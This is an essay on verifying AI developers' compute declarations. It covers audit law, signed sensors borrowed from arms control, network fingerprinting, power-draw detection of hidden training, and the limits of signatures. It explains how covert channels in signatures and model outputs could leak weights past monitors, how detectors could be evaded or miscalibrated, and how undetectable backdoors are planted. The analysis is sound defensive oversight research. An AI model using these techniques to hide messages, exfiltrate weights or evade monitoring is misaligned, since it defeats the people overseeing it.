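In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From January 2029, one of its new laws, AB 1405, will allow only auditors registered with a state agency to offer or conduct covered AI audits. Auditors register by filing information such as their certifications, services and audit procedure. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later compare a signed statement with the evidence behind it.

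AB 1405 bars auditors from any audit in which a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility at the audited company for the matter being audited in the previous 12 months.

The registry could serve as the list of authorised signers, with the agency certifying a key for each auditor. But registration looks like weak evidence of competence, since it consists mainly of filing information. A second law, SB 813, creates a stronger, voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations". *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives 2028 as the date for certifying them. An executive order of 18 September moved some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these verifiers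 inside AI companies.

California's laws do not require companies to have an audit, although an audit can reduce their liability for harm. The laws cover only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of a voluntary compute disclosure might therefore fall outside the laws, in which case anyone could sign it.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. But if developers disclosed compute every two weeks, a false figure could still stand for months before an auditor looked at it. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would override state law on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk.

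Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of that month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor is to check the safety of the models, which need not include checking how a company divides its compute.

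Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest, but the question is fair. If each company can choose any auditor, a valid signature shows only that the company found someone willing to sign.

### What a false signature costs

Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to go through a channel that punishes false reports, starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires large developers in California to publish. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which is about $1 million every half hour.

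Financial filings would be a stronger channel, and Dean and Larsen recommend moving to such a channel, or to direct regulation, as soon as possible. Bracewell's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said the agency would act against inaccurate statements about AI. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also lets investors sue over a materially false statement in the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. This liability extends to accountants who certified part of the document.

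Anthropic's filing already contains a rough compute disclosure. Tom's Hardware calculates from it that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. But these figures are partly estimated shares of spending, and they do not separate safety work from capabilities work. Anthropic also does not disclose how it decides the split. An auditor could build on such accounts, since a company would have to explain any difference between what it told investors and what it told the regulator.

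Liability might make the figures more accurate even if nobody is ever fined. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to have their own staff check the disclosures thoroughly, because they will want to be sure they aren't signing something false.

### Who pays for the audit

Auditing an AI company can take a lot of compute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Broadband Breakfast, warns of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with access to tokens and chips can hold AI companies to account.

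If every fortnightly audit cost as much in tokens as METR's investigation, the bill would be $10.4 million a year. That is under 0.1% of Anthropic's compute spending, so companies would have little reason to object to the cost. But it would be a serious problem for a small auditor, who would depend on the audited company for the money or credits. A regulator could charge the companies a fee and pay the auditors itself, so that companies could not reward lenient ones. Someone would still have to find enough competent auditors. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, describes METR as having a monopoly on trust.

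### Trade secrets and doubts about pacing

A fortnightly breakdown of compute would show competitors when a company was preparing a large training run, and descriptions of its projects could reveal more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider such concerns manageable for most information about AI research. They argue that the leading companies in the US and China probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in how far companies have automated their research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They still oppose legal mandates to publish this information and would reserve mandates for risk management.

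A company can be audited without making its compute breakdown public. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification, so the auditor could send the full breakdown to a regulator and publish only a signed statement that the company is below the cap. Competitors would learn much less, but the public would have to rely on the auditor and the regulator, and nobody else could spot a mislabelled project in the sample.

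Others doubt that slowing AI is a good idea. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, warns that a slowdown could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. It wants companies to move resources away from risky research only if automated AI research crosses a threshold set in advance. This objection applies more to an immediate cap than to the disclosures, because a government that waited for the threshold would still need a way to check that companies had moved their compute.

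Another worry is that China would overtake the US. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the US has about nine times as much AI compute and has room to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates weaken the objection, but they depend on how much China gains by following the US and on whether export controls hold.

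Even supporters of pacing disagree about whether to limit compute. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers to restrict companies' internal use of their newest models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as such a restriction or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland argues that restricting internal use would also require compute audits, because a company could otherwise run the restricted model on unaudited chips.

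## Signed readings from sensors the operator does not control

Auditors of compute disclosures work mostly from records the developer has written. A regulator could instead install its own sensors, for instance on Site A's power cables, and have each sensor sign its readings. The developer would no longer supply the figures, but it could tamper with the sensors because they would be in its building. The developer might also worry that the sensors were collecting more data than the regulator admitted.

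Arms-control researchers faced the same mutual suspicion when they planned how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground, so the plan was to put seismometers at each country's test sites. Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In treaty language, the host is the country where the sensor stands, and the monitor is the country that receives its readings. The data have to meet three demands:

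- The host cannot forge or alter a reading.
- The host can read everything the sensor sends, so it knows the sensor is not spying.
- Neither side can fake a reading and blame the other, so an outside arbiter can settle disputes.

### From a shared key to several signatures

In the older approach, the sensor and the monitor share one secret key. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts the result. The monitor decrypts the message and checks for the zeros. Someone who makes up a message without the key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the zeros.

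The host needs the key to read what the sensor is sending, but the key also lets it forge readings. As a compromise, the monitor can hand over each key once the message has arrived, but until then the host has to trust the monitor. Simmons notes that this may be too great a risk if the message is very long. An arbiter still cannot tell who wrote a message, because once both sides have the key, either could have written it.

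Public-key signatures resolve this conflict. The host has the verification key from the start, so it can read and check every message before passing it on, but cannot forge one.

It also matters who knows the signing key. If the monitor created the key, the monitor could sign a record of a nuclear test that never happened. A country could also disown a genuine record by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the solution, which is to have the seismometer package generate its own keys after both sides have sealed it.

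The country that built the package might still have hidden something inside. To reduce this risk, the builder can supply several packages and let the other side take some apart. If one of ten packages is doctored and the other side dismantles nine at random, the doctored one has a 10% chance of going into use.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposes chaining two or more authentication systems so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. At Site A, a sealed power meter could contain one signing unit from the developer and another from the regulator, and a reading would count only if both signatures verified. Forging a reading would then take both parties, as in a threshold scheme that requires every key holder, so the regulator could not invent a night of heavy use and the developer could not report a busy night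 as idle. Simmons concludes that an arbiter can be confident in such data, but he assumes that a suitable sensor already exists and that a cheater can manipulate only its data.

Engineers later tested signed data. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the treaty's monitoring network. In 1999, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reported a test in which a station that monitors radioactive material signed its data and a data centre verified them. The centre also sent the station authenticated commands, including one to replace its keys.

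Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe the Red Box, a device for warhead monitoring. It checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment, signs the data and sends them to the host, which reviews them and forwards them to the monitor. The host could withhold an unfavorable reading at this point, so readings would need serial numbers for the monitor to notice a gap.

### Messages hidden in signatures

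Even if the host can read every message, the signature may carry a second, hidden one. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of such hidden messages to 1978, when the US was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the US would have moved 100 missiles around among 1,000 silos, so that a first strike would have had to hit every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have reported one signed bit, showing whether the silo held a missile. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, because ten bits can take 1,024 values.

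*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984; first presented in 1983) gave the problem its name. *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) retells the story of two prisoners who may exchange letters as long as the warden can read them. In the simplest version, every letter has two valid signatures, and the sender uses one to convey a 0 and the other to convey a 1. The warden sees only a harmless letter with a valid signature.

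Many signature schemes offer far more choice, because each signature uses a new random number. In one devised by Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a random number r and produces a signature made up of two numbers, x and y:

x = w^r (mod p)  and  m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

Here m is the message, u is the signing key, and the prime p and the base w are public. A dishonest signer can use a secret message as r. An accomplice who knows u can then solve the second equation for r, its only unknown.

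For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7. The reading is m = 14, and the hidden message is 9. Then x = 5^9 = 11 (mod 23), and y = 15 satisfies 14 = 7 × 11 + 9y (mod 22). The host sees a reading of 14 with the valid signature (11, 15). The accomplice subtracts 7 × 11 from 14, which leaves 3 (mod 22), and solves 15r = 3 (mod 22) to get r = 9.

Simmons estimated that a signature made with a key of realistic length could hide a couple of hundred bits. A sensor that signed one reading per second could then leak about 2 megabytes a day. Copying the Site A model's 140 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take more than 170 years, but passwords or the settings of a training run are small enough to leak easily.

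Generating the keys inside the sealed package does not close the channel, because one method works even if the accomplice does not know the signing key. The signer tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature spell out the message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is quick for a computer.

The host therefore has to restrict how the sensor signs as well as what it signs. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a fully deterministic scheme such as RSA, which leaves the signer nothing to choose. Some versions of RSA add random padding, which would reopen the channel. The host cannot rely on a manufacturer's promise that the sensor calculates its "random" numbers from the message, because the host cannot check this without the signing key.

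The readings could also carry hidden data, because the last digits of a power measurement are mostly noise and a doctored meter could replace them. The developer could insist that the readings be rounded, or compare them with readings from its own meter.

### Fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster

A sensor on a network cable could reveal much more than a power meter, because it reads the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer keeps the data, and the regulator receives only the hashes. The regulator can later pick some hashes and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation that supposedly produced the data and checks whether the hashes match.

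If the developer secretly trained a model at Site A, it would have to send the weights out past the device to use them elsewhere. It would then have to explain 140 gigabytes of outgoing data that no declared job had produced.

The device handles each packet of data in four steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely, using random numbers prepared in advance.
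2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents, usually together with those of other packets.
4. It sends the hash to the regulator over a separate optical fibre.

The first two steps block hidden messages like those in signatures. For example, a sender could use port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections per second, this would carry about 10 megabytes a day. Packet timing can also carry information.

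Whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them too, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a string of bits, and then both reveal their strings. The device writes a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. As long as one side chose its bits at random, the other cannot control the result.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, passive components with no software, copy the light in the fibres so that both sides can watch what the device does without interfering. The developer can check that only hashes reach the regulator, and the regulator can check that the developer's equipment has not altered them. Both receive each hash at almost the same moment and can record the time. They should probably also sign the list of hashes at regular intervals. Otherwise, if their copies later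 differed, an arbiter could not tell which was right.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that answers customers' requests all year. If every token travelled in its own packet, the developer would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data and the regulator 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. In proportion, Site A would need about 52 petabytes, costing under €1 million. These storage estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and sensible packaging could cut them by several orders of magnitude.

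With 3,200 random checks, the regulator would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of the records.

The most serious gap is in the text the models produce. As with training transcripts, the secure facility has to tolerate small rounding differences when it repeats a computation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest developer could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, this is about 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. By the same estimate, Site A's 4,096 chips could leak the 140 gigabytes of weights in about 16 days. This worst case assumes the developer controls every output, but it shows that the design depends on inference the facility can repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that achieves this under fixed conditions.

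The device also cannot stop the developer from training a hidden model and using it inside the cluster. If the developer served customers from that model, the secure facility would get different answers when it ran the declared one. But the hidden model's answer to a single important question might be only a few bytes long, and Cankaya and colleagues concede that trying to block leaks this small is probably futile. They suggest adding sensors to the network between the chips.

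The device had not been built by June 2026. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at that faster rate, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. The design does not cover guarding the building against hidden radios and extra cables, which others would have to do.

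### Training detected from electric current

A power sensor does not need access to the developer's data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether the current flowing into a GPU reveals what kind of work the GPU is doing. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and idle time on a single Nvidia H200, using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up changes in the current through a cable.

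The test assumes an agreement under which the operator may run inference or leave the chip idle, but may not train. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only, and the model flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of prohibited training or of ways an operator might hide it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

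The monitor would be unlikely to catch all 188 episodes if its true miss rate were above about 1.6%. But that bound covers only the disguises Kimpson tried, on that chip. The alarm rate is more worrying. If each of Site A's 4,096 chips caused one alarm every 8.8 hours, the regulator would receive about 465 an hour. The true rate could be much lower or several times higher, since the estimate rests on a single alarm. The regulator could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off many monitors at once. But an unfamiliar, permitted job running on many chips could do the same.

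*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a broader set of recordings, also from a single H200, with 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a current probe on a GPU's power cables can distinguish training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, though not against every way of disguising a workload. The same paper cautions that inspectors will rarely get such close access to the chips, and examines a meter outside the chips instead.

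Training on many chips makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, because the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Each cycle lasts about a second, as does a training step at Site A. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds that such a meter could detect this rhythm. In small-scale training, the disguise that defeated the detector required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. With that much extra compute, the 30-day run at Site A would take between 58 and 110 days. However, the power data came from a model of a data centre, not from measurements of a real one, and other work with the same rhythm would also trigger the detector.

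Detectors of this kind could have exposed the failed run in May if the developer had reported those ten days as inference. They would be less useful for checking the June declaration, because the developer declared that run as training, and a run on 30 trillion tokens can have the same rhythm as one on 10 trillion. To tell those two apart, the regulator would need to know the total energy used. The 12,288 chips needed for the longer run would draw about three times as much power as the declared 4,096. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation compatible with a given power record. A coil like the one in the broader set of recordings could not measure total energy, because it registers only changes in current and not its steady level.

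Energy readings would also help check the six idle days in the developer's accounts for May. Suppose an idle chip draws 100 watts and a busy one 700. Site A's chips would then have used about 59 megawatt-hours over the six days if they were idle, and 413 if they were working. But if the developer declared inference and ran training instead, the total energy could be the same.

### Placement, seals and calibration

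A signed power reading lets the verifier rely on a measurement instead of the developer's log. But the signature shows only that a particular device produced the reading. The verifier still has to know that the device was in the right place, that nobody had opened it, and that it measured correctly.

Engineers would fit the test-ban seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig the tube out would shake the ground, and the seismometers would record the vibrations. A power meter has no similar protection. The developer could run a second cable around it, and the meter would correctly sign a reading that left out half the chips. Inspectors would have to trace the cables, and could compare the meter's readings with the electricity company's. Even a perfectly placed meter would not measure the power used by chips at an undeclared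 site.

A seal protects the inside of the sensor. In the enclosure proposed by Petrie and colleagues, any attempt to break in triggers a circuit that erases the signing key. The intruder could then no longer produce valid readings, and the regulator would notice that the readings had stopped. The circuit is separate from the main processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

If an intruder extracts the key, the whole protection fails at once, a weakness that Pierson and Robertson call "brittleness". They argue that keeping a key secret is much harder than protecting public information from being altered, especially when an opponent has physical access to the device. Simmons's chain of signatures reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the Site A meter had only two signing units, a developer that knew its own unit's key would need to steal only one more key to forge readings. A third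 unit from another country would make this harder.

The host also needs to inspect the equipment, which creates an opportunity to tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the rules for equipment that inspectors brought under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia. The inspectors had to send the equipment 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a facility that the host controlled. The paper concludes that arms-control researchers still have no general way to prove that no one has tampered with such equipment.

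A signed reading is accurate only if the meter is calibrated correctly. If someone set the Site A meter to show a third of the true power, 12,288 chips would appear to use as much power as 4,096, and every signature would still verify. An inspector could catch this by connecting a device with a known power consumption and checking the reading.

Kimpson's monitor needs another kind of calibration, because it learns what permitted work looks like from a reference recording. When he left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator trains a model while the regulator makes the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then raise no alarms during declared work and also miss hidden training, so the regulator would think everything was in order. The regulator should therefore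 supervise the recording, and could occasionally run a known training job to check that the alarm goes off.

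## What no signing policy can check

The policy checker PC, as Bellare and Fuchsbauer define it, takes only three strings as input: the policy, the message and the witness. If a signer can produce the same message and an acceptable witness whether or not an event took place, PC's output cannot depend on the event. No rule on signatures can therefore do the job of an inspector who tests a power meter with a known load.

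### The same signature in two worlds

Whether a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens at Site A in June or on 30 trillion, it can use the same key to sign a declaration of 10 trillion tokens and 4.2×10^24 FLOP. If the declaration is false, the developer has to invent the training log that serves as the witness, but PC returns 1 and the signature verifies in both cases.

A better scheme would not help. Bellare and Fuchsbauer call a scheme correct only if every message with an acceptable witness gets a signature that verifies, so a scheme that rejected the declaration in the dishonest world would fail their definition. Extractability guarantees that the signer had the witness, but a developer that invented a log does have it. Bellare and Fuchsbauer do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions, and it also applies to any other signature whose validity depends only on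 strings.

A signature is therefore evidence for a fact only to the extent that a valid witness is harder to produce when the fact is false. Suppose an honest developer always obtains a valid signature and a dishonest one obtains it with probability q. The signature multiplies the odds that the declaration is true by 1/q. Under the four-condition policy for Site A, q is 1, so the odds do not change. In the AFTune example, an enclave that rechecked 5% of the blocks had a 64% chance of exposing a large cut, so q is 0.36. A regulator who had put the chance of such a cut at 10% could lower that estimate to about 4% after seeing a valid signature.

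The schemes differ mainly in how hard or risky they make it to sign a false declaration. Under a policy-based signature, the signer only has to type a different token count. A bill of materials is just as easy to falsify if the developer writes it, but if a platform writes it, the developer has to break into the platform or train elsewhere. A public log makes it risky to sign a second, conflicting declaration, but it makes a single false one no harder or riskier. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer would have to produce another run that ended in the same weights, which is practically impossible.

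To cheat under the remaining schemes, a developer has to attack a device, deceive a person or hide hardware. To falsify an attestation report, it has to extract a chip's key or subvert the approved program. To make false compute accounts balance, it needs false certificates or unregistered chips. To defeat an audit, it has to mislead or bribe the auditor, and to defeat a sensor, it has to bypass, open or miscalibrate it.

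These drawbacks depend on the claim as well as the scheme. A proof of training is excellent evidence that certain data produced certain weights, but it doesn't show whether the developer carried out other runs.

### Inputs from outside and the origin of data

A regulator could also require a signature on the witness, for instance by having each machine sign its lines of the training log, but it would then need a reason to believe what the machines recorded. However many signatures the regulator adds, the chain has to end with a device or person that observed the event, and another signature cannot improve that observation.

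The chain can also end with someone who repeats the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one proposal in which the operator reports enough about a workload for a mutually trusted data centre to run it again. Ideally, the centre would announce only whether the declaration was correct. Both sides would have to trust the centre with information that, according to the paper, could in some futures be comparable in sensitivity to the location of nuclear weapons.

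Repeating the computation does not show who wrote the training data, because the developer chooses which dataset to commit to. Evidence of authorship has to be created when the text is written, for example as a publisher's signature or as usage records from the chips that generated it. Complete usage records would be hard to evade, because generating ten trillion tokens with a model as large as the one trained in June takes a third as much compute as that training run.

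### The absence of other runs

A witness can show that something exists, such as a log with a certain hash and token count. The claim that the developer carried out no other run is about all runs, and no string the developer could supply would rule out every other one. A policy can check that no entry in a committed log exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because the log is a finite list, but it cannot check that the log includes every run.

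Proposals for negative claims therefore tie each claim to a known set of chips. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, an operator that runs simulations unrelated to AI could combine its receipts into a statement that a particular set of chips did no AI work in a given month. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise allows limited negative claims about a data centre if the data centre verifiably records all or nearly all of its significant workloads.

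The same paper suggests working backwards from finished models. If every publicly available model matches a verified training run, a large unverified run is unlikely. This inference is sensible for a company that trains models to sell them, much weaker for one that keeps its best model for internal research, and useless for a secret government project.

### Totals over several declarations

The game that defines unforgeability for policy-based signatures ends by checking a single message. An attacker who signs a hundred permitted declarations therefore has not won, even if the compute they declare adds up to more than a legal limit. This is why the Site A key could sign both halves of a split run.

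A policy can limit total compute for the year if every declaration must include a running total, with the previous signed declaration as the witness. PC then checks that the new total equals the old total plus the new run's compute. The first half of the split run brings the total to 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The second half would bring it to 1.26×10^25, above the key's limit, so the key could not sign the second declaration.

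The developer could get around this by ignoring the first declaration and starting again from zero. Nothing in the strings would show that another chain existed. The scheme needs a record outside the developer's control, such as a public log that accepts only one successor to each declaration. Even then, the total would cover only the runs the developer declared.

### The purpose of the work

The same code, data and weights can serve different purposes, as the example of the model that finds security flaws showed. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to avoid questions of motive by listing types of activity. They want a list that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and that still slows AI progress when companies relabel their work.

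Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their requirements for a definition. A signing policy could enforce that definition by comparing GPU-hours with a cap. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and keep serving the public. They concede that its boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. That seems the right way to err, but someone still has to decide the doubtful cases.

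A signature also cannot show that a rule achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that even if a regulator can verify that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, it takes a separate analysis to show that the limit reduces the risk legislators were worried about.

### When the run took place

A log entry shows that a declaration existed by a certain time. To show that it did not exist much earlier, the developer can include in the declaration a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a public lottery on 1 June. Together, the log entry and the number establish roughly when the developer wrote the declaration, but not when it trained the model, which could have been in March.

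The lottery number can date the run if the developer has to derive the starting weights from it. Every later state of the model depends on the starting weights, so training could not have begun before the draw. If the developer logs the hash of the finished weights on 30 June and later proves that training from those starting weights produced them, the run must have taken place between the draw and 30 June. Without that proof, the developer could log the hash of weights from March and claim to have used the number. Even with the proof, a hidden run in March could have produced the training data.

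### Who used the key

A valid signature shows that somebody used a suitable key, but not that this was the person to whom the authority issued it.

Lending a key has usually been risky because the borrower could sign anything and keep a copy. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can remove that risk. *Liquefaction* (2024), a paper on blockchain assets, describes "key encumbrance", in which a program inside a TEE controls a key and its owner no longer does. The program can let someone else use the key for limited purposes without revealing it. For example, a voter could rent out a key for one election, and the program would stop the voter from using it to cast a different vote.

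An accredited auditor could use the same technique to sell a single signature. The program would sign only the developer's June declaration, so the auditor would not have to trust the developer with the key. The signature would be identical to one the auditor made after weeks of work.

*Liquefaction* mentions a countermeasure called proof of complete knowledge, which shows that one party knows the key directly and can use it without restriction. Such a proof would rule out this kind of rental. But the auditor could still sign whatever the developer sent, and a key that its holder can read is easier to steal than one locked in hardware.

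Regulators could also use the technique themselves. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a service that keeps users' keys in a TEE on a remote server. Users can delegate a key for a fixed period or number of uses, and can audit every operation performed with it. If the regulator could read the audit record, it would learn of any lending that went through the service. But the service identifies users by name and password, and an auditor can share a password too. The simplest answer is to make the registered holder legally responsible for everything the key signs.

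### Weights that pass every efficient test

A declaration might also make a claim about the finished model, for example that it contains no backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of model, no feasible test can detect a backdoor.

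In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a backdoor key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

One of their constructions can use a digital signature scheme to put a backdoor into any such model. The altered model treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, just as an outsider would have to forge one to alter a signed declaration.

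The more troubling result from Goldwasser and colleagues is white-box undetectability, which means that even a regulator who can inspect the weights could not detect the tampering. They prove it for random Fourier features, a method that fills one layer of the model with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Even a tester with the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible to tell these numbers apart from ones drawn as prescribed. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

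A signing policy's checker has to run in polynomial time, so by the theorem it cannot accept clean models noticeably more often than backdoored ones. A zero-knowledge proof of training would not help either if the trainer could choose the random numbers freely, because the trainer could hide the backdoor in those numbers and then run the training correctly.

The remedy is to stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the verifier supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. A lottery number used to date a run could also serve this purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the remedy works only if the customer specifies the algorithm and buys only computation. The developer of a large language model writes its own training program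 and selects its own data, which is the harder case.

Later work has strengthened the theorem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, people without the backdoor key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively. Their own construction works for networks with many layers whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input. The trainer chooses the matrix so that it maps a secret vector z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output, although the two inputs are far apart. Finding such a pair without z is infeasible under standard assumptions.

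"Statistically undetectable" means that even unlimited computing power would not help a tester much. The gap between honest and backdoored models shrinks roughly as √(m/n), while the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m). With hundredfold compression, that advantage is roughly 2^100. But the theorem does not rule out a test that accepts clean models about ten percentage points more often than backdoored ones, ignoring smaller factors.

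Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use. A developer could prove that it trained a model by revealing z, and anyone could check the claim with two queries. But the developer could also give z to someone else, who could then use it too.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without first detecting it, if the correct answers follow a known kind of rule. Suppose the rule is linear and the model is right on almost all inputs. To find the answer for x, a user can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. The correct answers to open-ended questions follow no such rule, so this method helps little with language models.

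Tan and colleagues take an experimental approach, nudging a model's weights in a series of small random steps and measuring how sharply its error on the training data rises. In their tests, this score flagged models with backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. A zero-knowledge proof of the score for VGG-11 takes about 89 minutes, far less than a proof of its training would. The method could catch many real backdoors, but not the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, which no efficient test can detect.

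Neither white-box theorem covers the Site A model, because language models normally train their first layer instead of filling it with fixed random numbers. Such models may still contain undetectable backdoors. A regulator should assume that nobody can currently certify from the weights that a model has no backdoor.

### What each property needs

The table lists what a regulator would have to add to a signing policy, and whom or what the regulator would then have to trust.

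| Property | Can a policy alone check it? | What makes it checkable | What the regulator must then trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures agree with each other | Yes | Nothing more | The authority's key |
| The inputs are true | No | A device or auditor that observed the run | The device's seal and calibration, or the auditor's honesty |
| There were no other runs | No | Compute accounting and a chip registry | The count of chips |
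| The total over several declarations is within a limit | Only within one chain of declarations | A log that accepts one successor to each declaration | The log's cosigners, and that the developer declared every run |
| The work had the stated purpose | No | A list of activity types and an auditor to apply it | The auditor's judgement |
| The data came from the stated source | No | Publishers' signatures, or usage records of the chips that generated the text | The publishers, or the completeness of the records |
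| The run took place in the stated month | No | An unpredictable starting number, a log entry and a proof of training | The source of the number, and the log |
| The registered holder used the key | No | A key service that records every use | The service, and that the holder did not share a password |
| The weights contain no backdoor | No, for some kinds of model | Random numbers from outside and a proof of training | The source of the numbers, the training program and the data |

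Most of the entries in the last column are useful only if the developer does not control them. If the developer compiled the chip registry, or ran the log without cosigners, the regulator would again have to rely on the developer's word.

### When deterrence is enough

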